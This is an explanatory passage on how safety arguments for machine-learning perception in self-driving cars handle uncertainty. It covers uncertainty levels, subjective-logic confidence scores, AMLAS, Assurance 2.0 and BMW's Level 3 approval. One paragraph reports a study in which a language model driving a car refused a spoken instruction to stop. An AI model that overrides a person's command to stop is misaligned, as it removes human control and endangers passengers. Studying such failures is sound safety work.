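| 1 | Chance variation in the world | How many people happen to step into the road today |
| 2 | The value of a measured probability | Whether recall on images like those tested is 96% or 98% |
| 3 | Whether the evidence is complete and relevant | Whether recall captures the misses that could cause a crash |
| 4 | The structure that produces the results | Which features the network uses and which conditions make it fail |

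They combine the levels with a separate severity scale, which runs from certainty through mild and severe uncertainty to ignorance. Uncertainty is mild if there is enough information for a precise judgement, and severe if people can make only a partial or subjective one. An argument deserves high confidence only if the uncertainty is no more than mild at each of the four levels.

Much of model uncertainty belongs on the fourth level. For a probability to be measurable, Dow writes, "the structure which generates these outcomes must also be known", either by logic or from observation. More images of the same kind narrow the interval on the second level, but they do not show which rule produced the results.

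Some researchers calculate an overall confidence score. A method by Goodenough and colleagues counts how many specific reasons for doubt the developers have eliminated. If they have eliminated three out of five, the score is 3/5. Herd and Burton warn that this does not mean 60% confidence, because the two remaining doubts may be trivial or decisive.

Their own method, subjective logic, divides each judgement into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. With r successes and s failures, these are

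b = r/(r + s + 2), d = s/(r + s + 2), u = 2/(r + s + 2).

For a network that recognised 470 construction signs correctly and missed 10, the belief is 0.975, the disbelief 0.021 and the uncertainty 0.004. A second judgement, such as how well calibrated the network is, then discounts the first. Discounting multiplies the first judgement's belief and disbelief by the belief in the second, and adds whatever they lose to the uncertainty.

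After the discount for calibration, the uncertainty is about 0.01, the same as if the team had tested only about 200 signs. Their cautious recall figure of 94% comes from this discount. If the test images also covered only 90% of the listed conditions, the uncertainty would rise to about 0.11, the same as if they had tested just 16 signs. That seems a strange way to treat missing coverage, since the 480 results still provide a lot of evidence about the conditions that the images do cover.

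Herd and Burton conclude that single figures such as recall overestimate performance. Their experiment gives good evidence that a single figure leaves out uncertainty, but it does not show that the figure is too high, because they did not compare the discounted figure with recall measured on the road or on an independent set of images.

### Can such an argument be convincing?

Burton and Herd think a convincing safety argument is possible if the system's behaviour is well understood, or if its surroundings and task are. A network that nobody can interpret might be acceptable for a simple, well-defined task, and a well-understood system might be acceptable in complex surroundings. If the surroundings, the task and the system are all highly uncertain, they consider a convincing argument inconceivable with the methods of 2023. A deep network that detects pedestrians in city traffic probably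 belongs in this last group.

Paterson and colleagues are more optimistic. They present AMLAS as a way to produce a complete safety case for a trained component, and report uses in healthcare, aerospace and the car industry. Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, who include an engineer from the self-driving company Wayve, object that much of the method is manual and that it concentrates on the period before release. A complete set of documents can also contain a weak argument that test results will hold on the road.

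Nolte and colleagues report that Philip Koopman objects to machine learning because it gives engineers weaker reasons to expect a safe system before they test it. A rigorous development process normally provides strong reasons, and testing then confirms or refutes the expectation. With a trained network, the safety argument has to rely more on tests, and demonstrating a very low failure rate this way takes more independent tests than anyone can run.

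Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues consider it difficult to rely on standards alone for end-to-end driving models because validated standards are lacking. They use a framework called Assurance 2.0, in which developers actively search for reasons why a claim might be false and must either refute each one or openly accept it as a remaining risk. The aim is a level of confidence that no credible new information would overturn. Few detectors could reach that level, since discovering a single jacket pattern that causes a detector to fail might overturn it.

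A structured safety argument can also show that a system is not ready. Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026), in *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, wrote one for language models that control a car from the driver's spoken commands. In their tests, one model refused an instruction to stop and several took too long to respond, so they marked parts of the argument as incomplete. Developers could treat an unsupported claim about a detector in the same way, although this study did not involve a perception network.

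BMW's experience suggests that a safety argument can satisfy regulators when the operating conditions are narrow enough. Regulators approved its Level 3 system for motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h, where pedestrians are rare. This fits Burton and Herd's advice to limit the complexity of the surroundings, but it is unclear whether the same approach would work for a detector in a busy city. Werling and colleagues say they gave up some realism in their published examples, particularly in the numbers, to make them clearer. Outside engineers can therefore study the method but cannot use the paper to check the figures behind BMW's approval.
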